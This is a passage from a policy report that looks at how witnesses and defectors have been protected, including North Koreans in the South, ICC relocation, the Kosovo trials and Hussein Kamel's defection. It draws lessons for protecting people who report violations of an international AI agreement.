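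The ministry says the new term will promote respect and integration. Cho Kyung-il, who heads the group Peace Agora, supports it because the older words suggest that people abandoned their hometowns. About 50 North Koreans rallied against the change in Seoul, and one of their leaders called leaving the North "part of our identity".

In October, South Korea's foreign ministry told lawmakers that changing the legal term for people who leave North Korea could make it harder to persuade other countries not to send them back. States drafting protection for people who report AI violations would face a similar choice of terms. "Whistleblower" might sound better at home, but a border official in a transit country might respond more readily to a term that made the danger of return clear.

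### Life in the South

The NKDB and a partner organisation surveyed 407 resettled people in late 2021. About 65 per cent had jobs, and those on salaries earned roughly 70 per cent of the South Korean average. Thirty-five per cent had felt continually sad or hopeless for more than two weeks in the past year, badly enough to affect their daily lives. Yet 74 per cent were very or somewhat satisfied with life in the South. The researchers warned that people might overstate their satisfaction to seem well adjusted.

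Some people do much worse than these averages suggest. After a mother and child from the North died in 2019, the government looked for others in trouble and found 553 people who urgently needed help with living or medical costs, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Unification Conducts Comprehensive Survey of Vulnerable North Korean Defectors*. By March 2023 it was monitoring about 1,200 people at risk and visiting about 120 of them each month, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Unification Focuses on Managing North Korean Defector Households in Crisis*. In 2025, 172 defectors were in prison, about one in 200 of everyone who had resettled, according to The Korea Times' *Number of incarcerated N. Korean defectors rises to 172 in 2025* (2026).

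Several defectors have entered South Korea's parliament. Cho Myung-chul became the first in 2012, and Tae Yong-ho, a former diplomat, and Ji Seong-ho, a human rights activist, won seats in 2020 (Park 2026, *South Korea's defectors-turned-lawmakers*). Many other defectors hide where they came from, and young people often work hard to lose their northern accents.

### Returns to the North and attacks in the South

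A few people try to go back. On 1 January 2022, a man climbed the border fences into North Korea a little over a year after resettling. Police had twice received warnings that he might leave. The usual support was not enough to keep him. According to Asia Economy, the ministry said he had been receiving help with housing, work, medical care and security. Park (2026) reported in *North Korean defector apprehended while moving toward inter-Korean border fence* that soldiers caught a resettled woman in her thirties heading towards the border in November 2026.

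Others return for their families. In 2019 one man travelled back through China to help his mother escape. South Korean intelligence traced his journey from phone records, and police questioned him for weeks to find out whether he was a spy. A judge sentenced him to six months in prison and two years of probation. A scientist whose parents were still in danger might take the same risk, so a host state should ask about relatives at the start and keep looking for ways to help them.

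North Korea has also attacked people who left. Yi Han-yong, a nephew of Kim Jong-il's former partner, moved to the South in 1982, changed his name and had plastic surgery. He later published a memoir about the ruling family. In February 1997 attackers shot him outside a flat near Seoul, and he died ten days later. South Korean investigators blamed North Korean agents but never caught the killers.

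Days before the shooting, Hwang Jang-yop, a senior ideologist of North Korea's ruling party, had sought asylum at a South Korean mission in Beijing. He lived in the South under heavy guard. In 2010 a South Korean court sentenced two North Korean agents to ten years in prison for plotting to kill him. The agents had entered the country posing as ordinary refugees, which is a good reason to screen newcomers carefully before placing them near people already in hiding.

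Careless handling of personal data can also expose people. In October 2026 South Korea's privacy regulator fined a non-profit organisation 7 million won after an employee launched a balloon carrying personal data on 131 resettled people towards North Korea. Kim (2026), in *Nonprofit fined after defector data found in balloon launched toward North Korea*, put the fine at $5,412, or about $41 for each person. A scheme for people who report AI violations would do better to keep names from outside contractors and charities where possible.

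### What other countries could not copy

South Korea gives North Koreans advantages that few host states could give someone who reports violations of an AI agreement. They already speak Korean, even if their accents and vocabulary differ. They are citizens without having to prove that they are useful or in danger. The government also regards them as its own people. Seo Jeong-bae, the head of Hanawon, told NPR that the centre was a symbol of the South's will to "welcome and embrace" all North Koreans (MPR News, 2023).

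A foreign scientist would have none of these advantages. She might need years of language training, and her right to stay would depend on immigration law and the host government's goodwill. Voters who accept spending on fellow Koreans might object to supporting a foreigner whose presence angers a major trading partner. She might find well-paid work more easily than most people who leave North Korea, but AI research is a small field, and a job in it could reveal her identity.

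## How the International Criminal Court relocates witnesses without territory of its own

South Korea can give people from the North citizenship, a subsidised flat and a local police officer. An AI verification body could provide none of these by itself, and neither can the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Court, based in The Hague, tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. It has no police force, cannot issue visas and governs no territory, so it runs its witness protection programme by asking states to take in people who would be in danger at home. That programme is probably the closest working model for one run by a verification body.

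### What the Court owes its witnesses

Article 68 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the ICC, requires the whole Court to protect witnesses' safety, wellbeing, dignity and privacy without harming the rights of the accused. The prosecutor has a particular duty to do this during investigations. Article 43(6) sets up a specialised unit in the Registry, the Court's neutral administration. That unit, now called the Victims and Witnesses Section, protects prosecution and defence witnesses, victims who appear in court and anyone else whom the testimony puts at risk.

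The Court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence let the Registrar negotiate relocation agreements with states and keep them confidential. The Registry's regulations set out who can enter the protection programme. Article 93 of the Statute requires member states to help protect witnesses, but no rule obliges a state to take in any particular person.

The Court relocates witnesses abroad only as a last resort. Protection starts with keeping contact discreet. Investigators try to meet a witness away from home, give them a plausible reason for the trip and involve as few other people as possible. In some countries the Court has set up a 24-hour initial response system. A witness who fears an attack can call for help, and local partners take them somewhere safe while the Section decides what to do next. Judges can order pseudonyms, distorted voices and closed hearings. If none of this is enough, the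 Section can move the witness within the country or, failing that, out of it.

Courtroom measures usually hide a witness from the public but not from the accused, who needs to know who is testifying to prepare a defence. A verification body would not be trying anyone, so it could keep a reporter's name from the government she had exposed. This advantage over the ICC might spare some reporters from having to move, though probably not those in very small projects.

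### One witness's route abroad

A hypothetical driver worked for a militia leader and heard him order an attack on a village. The driver has a wife, three children and a widowed mother.

ICC investigators interview the driver and decide that he is in danger. He cannot apply for protection himself, so the prosecutor or a lawyer in the case has to apply for him. Under the regulations, the Victims and Witnesses Section then considers his role in the case, whether his contact with the Court has endangered him or his close relatives, and whether he agrees to enter the programme. In its early cases, the Section also required a high likelihood that someone would harm or kill the witness unless it acted.

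The Registrar makes the decision. If the Registrar approves, the driver signs a protection agreement. Only then does the Court start looking for somewhere to send him, whereas a US witness would already be on the way to a new town.

The Registry sends a confidential request to a state, which may or may not have a relocation agreement with the Court. The International Criminal Court's *Report of the Court on Cooperation* (2024) gives an average reply time of 36 days for requests of all kinds from the Registry's headquarters. This average leaves out requests that states had not yet answered, so the true wait is longer.

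The state decides under its own immigration and security rules and can refuse, like a Baltic government asked to host a neighbour's witness. It might do so because of the driver's years with the militia, the cost of housing six people or its relations with his country. The Registry would then have to ask another state while the family waited in temporary accommodation.

If a state accepts the family, the Section arranges their travel documents and journey. The host state's authorities take over when the family arrives and handle residence papers, housing, schools and language lessons. The driver may later testify in The Hague or by video link, which four of the Court's 13 witnesses used in the year to September 2025.

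The Court's involvement decreases as the family settles. According to the International Criminal Court (2025), a significant share of its protection cases need active management and financial support. In others, relocation has dealt with the main danger, and the Section only keeps in touch from a distance. Those families then depend mostly on the government that volunteered to take them for their safety.

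A scientist in a secret AI project could not safely wait that long. But a verification body would need far fewer places than the ICC, and it could ask a few states to approve them before it knew who would need them.

### Why prosecutors cannot relocate witnesses themselves

The Court settled who controls relocation in the case of Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, two Congolese militia leaders accused over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors thought the Registry's test for admission was too strict, so they began moving witnesses on their own, which they called "preventive relocation". They did this while the Registrar was still deciding whether to admit a witness, and even after the Registrar had refused.

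In April 2008 a pre-trial judge ordered the prosecutors to stop moving witnesses themselves and excluded some of the evidence from witnesses they had already moved. The prosecutors dropped charges of sexual slavery as a result, then restored them after the Registry took the witnesses into its own programme.

The prosecutor appealed, and in November 2008 the Appeals Chamber ruled against him by three votes to two. The majority held that the prosecutor cannot relocate a witness on his own authority, either before the Registrar decides or after the Registrar refuses. It accepted that the prosecutor has a general duty to protect witnesses, but held that this duty does not include relocation. The two dissenting judges read the prosecutor's powers more broadly.

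The majority gave practical reasons as well as legal ones. Relocation cuts a person off from family and familiar surroundings, perhaps for life, so it needs careful long-term planning by specialists. The Statute gave this work to a unit that has the expertise and serves both sides. If prosecutors could overrule the unit whenever they disagreed, the Court would in effect have two protection programmes with different standards.

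Under the ruling, prosecutors can still ask the Section for temporary protection in an emergency while it completes its assessment. If they think the Registrar has wrongly refused someone, they can ask the judges to decide. A refused witness therefore has some prospect of an independent review, unlike the CIA's defectors and US federal witnesses.

The ruling also protects the credibility of the evidence. A house in a safe country is worth a great deal to a poor witness, and defence lawyers will suggest that prosecutors used it to buy the testimony. This is harder to argue when a neutral office offered relocation based only on the danger to the witness. A verification body would face the same accusation from any government it investigated, so its inspectors should not decide who gets relocated, though they would still need a way to get someone to safety within hours.

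### How many people the Court protects

By September 2025 the Court counted 137 witnesses and victims it had protected or relocated, up from 119 a year earlier. It estimated that they had 616 dependants by multiplying 137 by the historical average of 4.5 per person, because the actual number of dependants had fluctuated so much.

Together they total about 750 people, roughly as many as the US marshals were actively protecting in 2012. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ICC keeps counting people whose cases need little attention. It also adds each year's new cases to the old ones, so its total tends to rise even if demand stays flat. In this count, the Court does not separate people it moved abroad from those it protected in other ways.

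The number of host states has stopped growing. By 2024 the Court had 124 member states and had signed 24 relocation agreements. It signed none the following year. The Registry said in 2024 that it was spending significant resources finding one-off solutions instead.

The Court had about €187 million to spend on all its work in 2024, including investigations and trials. Spending on individual witnesses is confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge it. In November 2024, internal auditors reviewed how the Court accounts for this money.

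A separate Special Fund for Relocations, created in 2010, uses voluntary donations to pay for relocation in states that are willing to take witnesses but cannot afford to. This gives the Court more host countries to choose from. A witness from central Africa may settle more easily in a nearby country with a familiar language than in northern Europe, though the people threatening him may also reach him more easily there. The Court recently loosened the fund's rules so that it could spend donations more flexibly on direct relocation costs. Its auditors examined the fund in June 2025.

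A verification body would find a similar fund useful, but the fund should not depend on donations, because donors can stop giving at any time and relocated families have continuing expenses such as rent. Regular contributions from every state in the agreement would be safer. A state that violated the agreement would then already have helped pay to protect the person who exposed the violation.

### Why signed agreements do not guarantee places

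Several states that signed relocation agreements with the International Criminal Court have never taken a witness. In its 2024 report, the court noted this "with regret" and asked them to accept "even only one family per year".

Meeting this modest request would make a large difference. The number of protected witnesses and victims rose by 18 in the year to September 2025. If each of the 24 signatories had taken one family, the Court would have had more places than new cases, even if every case had required relocation abroad. The increase is only a rough guide to demand, because the Court also revised its records that year.

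A relocation agreement settles in advance how the Court and the state will handle requests, but it does not guarantee any witness a place, because the state still considers each person separately. A foreign ministry can sign one to show support for international justice, and the interior ministry can later turn down every family. Since the agreements and requests are confidential, a state that always refuses faces almost no political consequences.

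The Court has had similar trouble finding homes for people it releases. Prosecutors withdrew their charges against Maxime Mokom, a suspect from the Central African Republic, in October 2023. The Court said his release showed how little it could do without help from its member states.

An agreement on AI could avoid some of this by setting a minimum number of places for each host and a deadline for replies, and by publishing how many requests each state had refused, without names. States might resist a fixed commitment, but the numbers would be small. Ten states each offering one family place a year would probably be more than enough, and their commitment would be more useful than dozens of signatures on a framework agreement.

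### Witnesses against a president

The Kenya cases tested the system against defendants who held state power. After a disputed election in December 2007, violence killed more than 1,100 people. The ICC charged several prominent Kenyans, including the politicians Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto. The two men had been on opposite sides in 2007, but in March 2013 they ran together and were elected president and deputy president, so witnesses had to testify against the leaders of their own country.

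The first case collapsed that month, when prosecutors dropped charges against Francis Muthaura, a former head of the civil service. Their key witness had taken back a crucial part of his evidence and admitted accepting bribes. Prosecutors said that other people who might have given important evidence had died or were too afraid to testify.

The case against Kenyatta also collapsed. In December 2013 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the judges that one witness was no longer willing to testify and another had confessed to lying about a critical event. She also accused the Kenyan government of withholding records. She withdrew the charges a year later.

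The trial of Ruto and his co-accused, the radio presenter Joshua Sang, began in September 2013. According to Bensouda, 17 witnesses who had agreed to testify later withdrew. The judges summoned some of them to testify by video link from Kenya, and several said that their earlier statements were false. The trial judges admitted some of those statements anyway. In February 2016 the Appeals Chamber reversed that decision because the trial judges had relied on a rule that the Court changed after the trial began.

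Two months later the trial judges ended the case by two votes to one, because the remaining evidence was too weak. They did not acquit either man, and they left prosecutors free to bring new charges. Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the majority, called it a mistrial and blamed political meddling and interference with witnesses.

The Court accused three Kenyans of bribing or trying to bribe prosecution witnesses. Paul Gicheru, a lawyer, surrendered in 2020 and went on trial in February 2022. He died that September before the judges reached a verdict, and the Court closed his case. The other two, Walter Barasa and Philip Kipkoech Bett, have never faced trial, and the warrants the Court issued for them in 2013 and 2015 were still outstanding in September 2025.

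At least one person connected to the trial was killed. Meshack Yebei, whom Ruto's lawyers described as an important defence witness, disappeared in western Kenya in December 2014 and was later found dead. The Registry said it had offered him a safe place to live elsewhere. Prosecutors said he had been involved in the scheme to corrupt their witnesses. Nobody has publicly established who killed him or why.

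The cases may have collapsed for reasons other than poor relocation by the ICC. Ruto and Kenyatta denied the charges, and their lawyers argued that witnesses had invented the evidence, in some cases to get a new life abroad. Weak investigations may also have left prosecutors too dependent on a few witnesses. Relocation could not have prevented much of the alleged interference anyway, because a family that is safe in another country can still get a phone call from a cousin who passes on an offer of money or describes a visit from the police.

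Pressure on witnesses is another reason for a verification body to collect documents and technical records at the start, so that it does not depend on a reporter's word. Criminal trials rarely have equivalent records, because the most important evidence is often what a witness heard someone order. Intimidation also damaged trials over the war in Kosovo, where the accused again had powerful supporters at home.

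### The witnesses who asked to stay

In March 2011 the Congolese government sent four prisoners to The Hague to testify for the defence in two ICC trials. Three of them, Floribert Ndjabu, Pierre-Célestin Mbodina and Sharif Manda, gave evidence in the case against Katanga and Ngudjolo. Congo had held them without trial since 2005 in connection with the killing of nine UN peacekeepers. In court, they implicated President Joseph Kabila's government in the attack on Bogoro. They then applied for asylum in the Netherlands, saying Kabila's government would punish them if they returned.

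When a state lends the Court a prisoner as a witness, the Rome Statute requires the Court to return the prisoner without delay afterwards. This conflicted with the Court's duty to protect its witnesses. In June 2011 the trial judges delayed the three men's return so that they could pursue their asylum claims.

The judges held that the Court must protect people from dangers that arise from their testimony, but is not responsible for assessing every risk of persecution they might face at home. International law forbids sending people back to persecution or torture. The judges accepted that the Court could not ignore this rule, but said that only a state with territory could really apply it, because only a state could let someone stay.

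The Dutch government did not want to take the men either, arguing that they were the ICC's responsibility and that ordinary Dutch asylum law did not apply to them. In December 2011 a Dutch court disagreed and told the government to process their claims in the normal way. The men stayed in the ICC's detention centre in the meantime. Another court ordered the government to discuss taking over their custody, but an appeal court overturned that order in December 2012.

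The fourth prisoner, Bède Djokaba Lambi Longa, had testified for Thomas Lubanga, another militia leader. He took the Netherlands to the European Court of Human Rights over his continued detention, and in October 2012 that court declared his complaint inadmissible. It found that although he was on Dutch soil, the ICC was holding him under its arrangement with Congo, so his detention did not fall within Dutch jurisdiction. The court also held that a country does not have to review the detention of everyone an international tribunal holds on its territory.

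The Dutch authorities refused asylum to the other three because they suspected the men of serious crimes, which exclude a person from refugee status. In June 2014 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, ruled that the government could send them back. The court relied partly on Congo's assurances to the ICC about how it would treat the men. They returned to Congo the following month, more than three years after arriving to testify.

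An AI scientist would probably have a stronger asylum claim. She would be unlikely to face a war crimes allegation, and if she came to the verification body's offices as a free person, she could apply under the host country's ordinary law. She could still wait years while the body and the host argued over who was responsible for her. The body's headquarters agreement should settle in advance which authority will decide her claim and where she can live until then, and it should bar anyone from sending her home before the decision is final.

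### Sanctions and spies

The ICC now has to protect witnesses while powerful states attack the Court itself. The United States had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, and on 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the whole institution. The US government objects to the Court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the sanctions cut the Court off from US dollars, financial services and technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it.

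The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the UN General Assembly in November that the effects of sanctions reach victims and witnesses (Akane (2026), *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*). She spoke by recorded message because of the sanctions. The most obvious route is financial. The Trust Fund for Victims (2026), which delivers reparations ordered by the Court, warned that sanctions could disrupt the financial channels it depends on. The protection programme is presumably vulnerable in the same way, because it has to pay for flats, flights and doctors in several countries. If a bank refused a transfer, a hidden family could be left without rent, and an urgent attempt to pay some other way might reveal where they live.

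Sanctions could also weaken the groups that help witnesses reach the Court. Human Rights Watch's *Briefing Note for the Twenty-Fourth Session* (2025) described severe effects on human rights organisations, some of which the United States had sanctioned directly. Potential witnesses often trust a local organisation more than a foreign investigator, and may never come forward without that organisation's help.

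Technology is the other weak point. The Court suffered cyberattacks in 2023 and June 2025. After the first, it said that the evidence pointed to espionage and promised to contact anyone whose data the attackers had compromised. It described the second as sophisticated and targeted, and said that it had quickly contained it. It has not publicly reported that the attackers obtained the locations of protected witnesses. Infiltrators are also a threat. In 2022 Dutch intelligence announced that it had stopped a Russian military intelligence officer, posing as a Brazilian, from starting an internship at the Court.

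A verification body would attract the same kind of attention. It should keep the names and addresses of relocated people off its main network and, where possible, let only the host state hold them. It would also need banks and software suppliers in more than one country. The Court was already addressing its dependence on technology before October. The Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026), published in June, includes a review of an initiative called Operation Tech Autonomy.

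The number of possible host states may be shrinking too. Akane said that six states had given notice of withdrawal from the Court in the past reporting year and that a seventh had since taken steps to leave, although Hungary had reversed its decision. A state that withdraws keeps the obligations it took on as a member, but these may not cover a voluntary promise to look after a family. Relocation agreements for people who report AI violations should therefore be separate from the AI agreement and include a withdrawal clause, like the Salzburg Forum's, that covers existing cases.

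## How witnesses were intimidated in the Yugoslavia and Kosovo trials

Two courts in The Hague have tried leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an ethnic Albanian guerrilla force that fought Serbian rule, over the 1998–99 war in Kosovo: the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court that closed in 2017, and the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, which are still at work. The defendants in the ICC's Kenya cases held high office, but the KLA leaders were also heroes to many people at home. Witnesses could therefore face pressure from neighbours, relatives and old comrades as well as from the accused.

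### How a community works out who testified

ICTY judges could hide a witness's name from the public with courtroom measures like the ICC's. They could also withhold it from the accused, but only until the defence needed it to prepare for trial. Moving the witness abroad can still protect them after the accused learns their name, but it leaves relatives at home exposed, as in the Marengo case.

In Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people, people could also identify a witness without a leak. Suppose soldiers held six villagers in a barn and only two survived. Anyone who knows the story can guess who described the barn to a court, even if the judges use a pseudonym. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ramush Haradinaj, Idriz Balaj, Lahi Brahimaj* (2008), the judges wrote that small communities and "tight family and community networks" made it difficult to guarantee anonymity.

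A secret AI project could involve fewer people than a village. If inspectors ask about a training run that crashed on a particular night, the government may need to question only the three engineers who were on duty to find the reporter. Before using a fact, a verification body should work out how many people knew it. If few did, the body should look for another plausible source, such as electricity records, or relocate the reporter first.

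### The Haradinaj trials

Ramush Haradinaj commanded KLA forces in western Kosovo and later became prime minister. In March 2005 the ICTY charged him, Idriz Balaj and Lahi Brahimaj with crimes against civilians whom the KLA suspected of helping Serbian forces. The ICTY's *Haradinaj, Balaj, and Brahimaj Appeal Judgement* (2010) records that Haradinaj stepped down as prime minister and surrendered.

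The trial began in 2007, and many witnesses were afraid to take part. The judges hid the identities of 34 prosecution witnesses from the public. They also subpoenaed 18 people, mainly because these people were still afraid to testify after being offered such protection. Thirteen eventually appeared. Two men agreed to testify only after police had arrested them and sent them to The Hague. Another witness, Witness 55, stopped partway through his evidence because he feared for his safety. The judges then excluded his testimony because the defence had been unable to question him.

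The judges refused to compel one extremely distressed witness to testify. The tribunal's witness section had warned that calling this person without a threat assessment was risky, and the prosecutors had not arranged one.

In April 2008 the judges acquitted Haradinaj and Balaj and sentenced Brahimaj to six years for torture. They acknowledged that they had never heard from a few witnesses who were expected to testify about central parts of the case.

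The prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judges should have given them more time to secure testimony from two crucial witnesses. In July 2010 the Appeals Chamber agreed, with Judge Patrick Robinson dissenting, and ordered a partial retrial. The ICTY's *Judgement Summary for Haradinaj et al* (2010) explains that the trial judges had put their timetable ahead of potentially important testimony and had not appreciated how seriously intimidation threatened the trial.

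One of the missing witnesses was Shefqet Kabashi, a former KLA member who lived in the United States and had applied for asylum there. He had refused to answer questions at the first trial, once in the courtroom and once by video link. He came back voluntarily for the retrial, although he knew the tribunal would detain him. According to IWPR's *Witness Refuses to Testify in Haradinaj Trial*, he pleaded guilty to contempt but still refused to answer most questions.

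Kabashi never clearly explained why he would not testify. SENSE's *Why Won't Kabashi Testify Against Haradnaj and Others* reported that he "didn't know" whether he was worried about anyone else's safety, but described other witnesses to the same crimes as "killed or disappeared". Either fear for people in Kosovo or loyalty to former comrades would explain his silence. In either case, he refused to talk even though he lived on another continent.

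In November 2012 the judges acquitted all three men on the retrial counts. According to the ICTY's *Haradinaj, Balaj, and Brahimaj Acquitted on Retrial* (2012), they accepted that several prisoners had suffered torture or cruel treatment at a KLA compound. But they found no direct evidence that these crimes were part of a plan the three men shared. The presiding judge said the evidence showed that Haradinaj had objected when he heard about mistreatment, according to DW's *Acquittal in Kosovo retrial* (2012). Haradinaj became prime minister again in 2017.

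The acquittals mean that the prosecutors did not prove their case. They do not show what the absent or silent witnesses would have said, and that testimony might have helped either side. The intimidation does not prove that the accused were guilty, because supporters can threaten witnesses without being asked.

### A Kosovo court outside Kosovo

Kosovo's parliament created the Specialist Chambers in 2015, after a Council of Europe report accused KLA leaders of serious crimes and an EU investigation then found enough evidence to bring charges. The Chambers belong to Kosovo's legal system but sit in The Hague and have foreign judges, prosecutors and staff, mainly because witnesses would not have felt safe testifying at home. This also keeps the files away from local police stations and courthouses, where a clerk might be related to a suspect.

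The Chambers' Witness Protection and Support Office works much like its counterpart at the ICC. It serves both sides, advises judges on protective measures and relies on other states to take in anyone it relocates. The EU provides most of the Chambers' money, and several other countries contribute.

### The files that reached the war veterans

Three times in September 2020, someone delivered confidential prosecution files to the KLA veterans' association in Pristina. The files included the names and personal details of witnesses and potential witnesses. The association's leaders, Hysni Gucati and Nasim Haradinaj (not the former prime minister), held press conferences and invited journalists to look at the documents. A judge ordered them to hand over the first batch and stop spreading it, but they publicised the later ones as well. They said the public had a right to know how the prosecutors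 were working with Serbia.

The Chambers had both men arrested that month. In May 2022 judges convicted them of obstructing officials, intimidating witnesses and violating the secrecy of proceedings, and sentenced each to four and a half years in prison. Appeal judges cut three months from each sentence in 2023. The trial did not establish who had leaked the files.

The convictions may discourage others from publishing leaked files, but they could not make the witnesses' names secret again. Once a witness's identity is public, officials can only guard or move the witness.

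Punishing someone for exposing protected witnesses may not stop them from doing it again. Between 2009 and 2012 the ICTY convicted Vojislav Šešelj, a Serbian nationalist politician, of contempt three times. The first two were for revealing details about protected witnesses in his books, and the third was for refusing to remove such material from his website.

Relocation programmes normally take in one household at a time, but a leaked list could endanger dozens at once. If host states promise places in advance, they should promise enough for such an emergency. A verification body should also avoid keeping a list of people it only hopes to approach, because a leak would expose them to a danger they hadn't agreed to face.

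### Instructions from a detention centre

Hashim Thaçi was the KLA's political chief and later Kosovo's prime minister and president. He resigned in 2020 to face war crimes charges, and his trial with three other former KLA leaders opened in April 2023.

That same month, Sabit Januzi and Ismet Bahtijari approached a prosecution witness to persuade him to withdraw his evidence. They and a third man, Haxhi Shala, later pleaded guilty. Early in 2025, judges sentenced Januzi and Bahtijari to two years each and Shala to three.

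Thaçi also tried to influence witnesses from detention in The Hague. *Dënimi i Thaçit* (Xhemajliu, 2026) reports the court's findings on a visit from Fadil Fazliu on 2 July 2023. Thaçi described Rrustem Mustafa, who was due to testify, as a "decisive" witness. He told Fazliu that Mustafa should keep his answers short and deny that the KLA's General Staff had given him money, supplies or weapons. Thaçi worried that Fazliu would forget the instructions and insisted that he write them down.

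Fazliu suggested that his son contact Mustafa under the pretext of reconciling their two families after a shooting incident. The son arranged for his father and Mustafa to meet the next day. The court accepted that reconciliation might have been a genuine reason for the families' contacts, but found that Fazliu also passed on Thaçi's instructions. A protection office would have struggled to spot this approach, because a visit to settle a family dispute would have looked normal.

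On 17 November 2026 the court convicted Thaçi of attempted obstruction and contempt and sentenced him to 17 months in prison. ABC News' *EU-backed court convicts Kosovo ex-President of attempting to obstruct justice* (2026) reports that the court acquitted him on two other counts. Fazliu and a second visitor, Bashkim Smakaj, received 12 months each but went free because they had already spent that long in detention. Hajredin Kuçi received a suspended one-month sentence for contempt, and the court acquitted Isni Kilaj. Prosecutors plan to continue investigating obstruction, according to 24 Orë's *Dënimi i Thaçit dhe të tjerëve, ZPS-ja* (2026).

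The main trial had ended two months earlier. The Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026) reports that judges convicted all four men of war crimes, including the murder of 96 people and the torture of 303, but acquitted them of crimes against humanity. Thaçi and Jakup Krasniqi each received 25 years in prison, Kadri Veseli 18 and Rexhep Selimi 13. This judgment and the obstruction judgment are open to appeal.

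The judges described "a persistent climate of witness intimidation". Several prosecution witnesses had taken back earlier statements, lied or recited lines they had learned. The case survived, perhaps because it covered so many crimes that the prosecutors did not depend on any one witness. A case about a secret AI project, though, might depend on the one person who reported it.

Witnesses in the Thaçi case now have to live with the public reaction to the September verdict, which Kosovo's foreign minister called "a terrible judgment for Kosovo, for our people and for our liberation war". An AI scientist who reported a violation could face similar hostility if her country saw its AI programme as a national achievement, and that hostility might extend to relatives who knew nothing about her report.

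The ICTY had also punished people for interfering with witnesses. JURIST's *ICTY appeals chamber rules on interfering with Haradinaj witnesses* (2009) reports that the appeal judges upheld the conviction of Bajrush Morina, who had pressured a protected witness not to testify. They cleared his co-accused, Astrit Haraqija, for lack of evidence. The tribunal had already convicted a journalist, Baton Haxhiu, of revealing a witness's identity.

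| Offender | Court | What the offender did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haxhiu | ICTY | Published a protected witness's identity | €7,000 fine |
| Morina | ICTY | Pressed a witness not to testify | 3 months |
| Gucati and Nasim Haradinaj | Specialist Chambers | Publicised leaked files | 4 years 3 months each, after appeal |
| Januzi, Bahtijari and Shala | Specialist Chambers | Pressed a witness to withdraw | 2 to 3 years |
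| Thaçi | Specialist Chambers | Sent instructions to witnesses and revealed confidential information | 17 months |

Thaçi's 17 months add less than 6 per cent to his 25-year sentence, so a defendant like him has little reason to fear the extra time. The threat of prison probably has more effect on the friends and relatives who carry the messages. It would hardly deter a government's own agents, who could threaten a whistleblower's family with official approval and never leave the country. The court could also monitor Thaçi's visitors because he was in custody, but a verification body could not monitor the officials it was investigating in this way.

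### Who protects witnesses after a court closes

The ICTY closed at the end of 2017, but its witness protection orders remain in force. A smaller UN body, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, took over these orders and those of the tribunal for Rwanda, which together cover about 3,200 people.

Most of this work is keeping old secrets. For example, if a prosecutor in Bosnia wants to use a protected witness's testimony in a new case, the Mechanism's judges have to decide whether to change the protection order. Its Witness Support and Protection Unit deals with the witnesses, and its prosecutors investigate people who may have broken the orders.

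The Mechanism has fewer and fewer people to do this. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals* (2025) describes "significant downsizing" across the Registry, which carries out and monitors the protection orders. The Mechanism has been closing its field offices, including those in Sarajevo and Kigali. Its prosecutors carried out ten fact-finding missions on fugitives, contempt and requests to review judgments in 2024, but planned three for 2026.

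The next steps depend on the UN Security Council. In the budget proposal, the Secretary-General expected the Council to review the Mechanism in 2026 and possibly to continue, transfer or end some of its functions. The Council had asked for reports on moving the archives and transferring the supervision of prison sentences. The Secretary-General was also preparing options for witness protection.

A transfer to national authorities could endanger some witnesses. Someone who testified against a country's soldiers might not want that country's police to hold their file. The Mechanism has already referred a newer contempt case against Šešelj and others, which also concerns protected witnesses, to the courts of Serbia, where Šešelj has long been a prominent politician.

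An AI verification body could close sooner than a court, because its member states might abandon the agreement after a serious violation. The people who reported the violation would still be in hiding. The agreement should therefore name a successor from the start, set aside money for it, and bar it from identifying people to the states they reported. If no successor is willing to take the files, the body should destroy its own copies once each host state confirms that it will keep protecting the people it took in.

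## Two weapons insiders who went home and were killed

The Kosovo trials showed that events at home can silence a witness who lives on another continent. Ties to home can also lead people to return to the governments they have exposed. Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in 1995, returned six months later, and was killed within days. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear researcher, went home in 2010 after about a year in the United States, and Iran executed him six years later.

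### Kamel's flight to Jordan

Kamel was a cousin and son-in-law of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked whether Iraq complied, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear inspections. By mid-1995 Iraq's concealment had nearly succeeded. The journalist Robin Wright says in Frontline's *A defector's revelations* that many inspectors believed Iraq had handed over most of its weapons and were prepared to report this.

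Kamel told TIME's Dean Fischer that he left Baghdad on the evening of 7 August 1995 in an official motorcade, pretending to be going to a conference in Bulgaria. Border officials never asked for his passport. He reached Amman, Jordan, early the next morning with his wife, their children and his brother, who had married another of Saddam's daughters. Kamel said he left because he objected to Iraq's wars and executions. Press reports put more weight on his feud with Saddam's violent elder son, Uday.

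King Hussein of Jordan granted the party asylum. The White House (1995) called this "an act of courage" and said the United States would support Jordan if Iraq retaliated.

### What he told the inspectors

On 22 August, Kamel spent about three hours with Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and two other inspectors, one of them from the IAEA. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the conversation.

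Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles, and that he himself had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed. But Iraq had kept the means to start again, including missile blueprints and two launchers. He named two people who would know where the launchers were and said that weapons staff had taken documents home. He also confirmed that Iraq had lied about where its engineers developed centrifuges to enrich uranium.

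Parts of his account were shaky. When the inspectors asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons before or after inspections began, he said after, then appeared to say before. He denied that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb, although Iraq's government had already told the inspectors about it. So the inspectors still needed physical evidence. In January 1996 Ekeus told Clawson and Pipes that he had no solid proof that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax.

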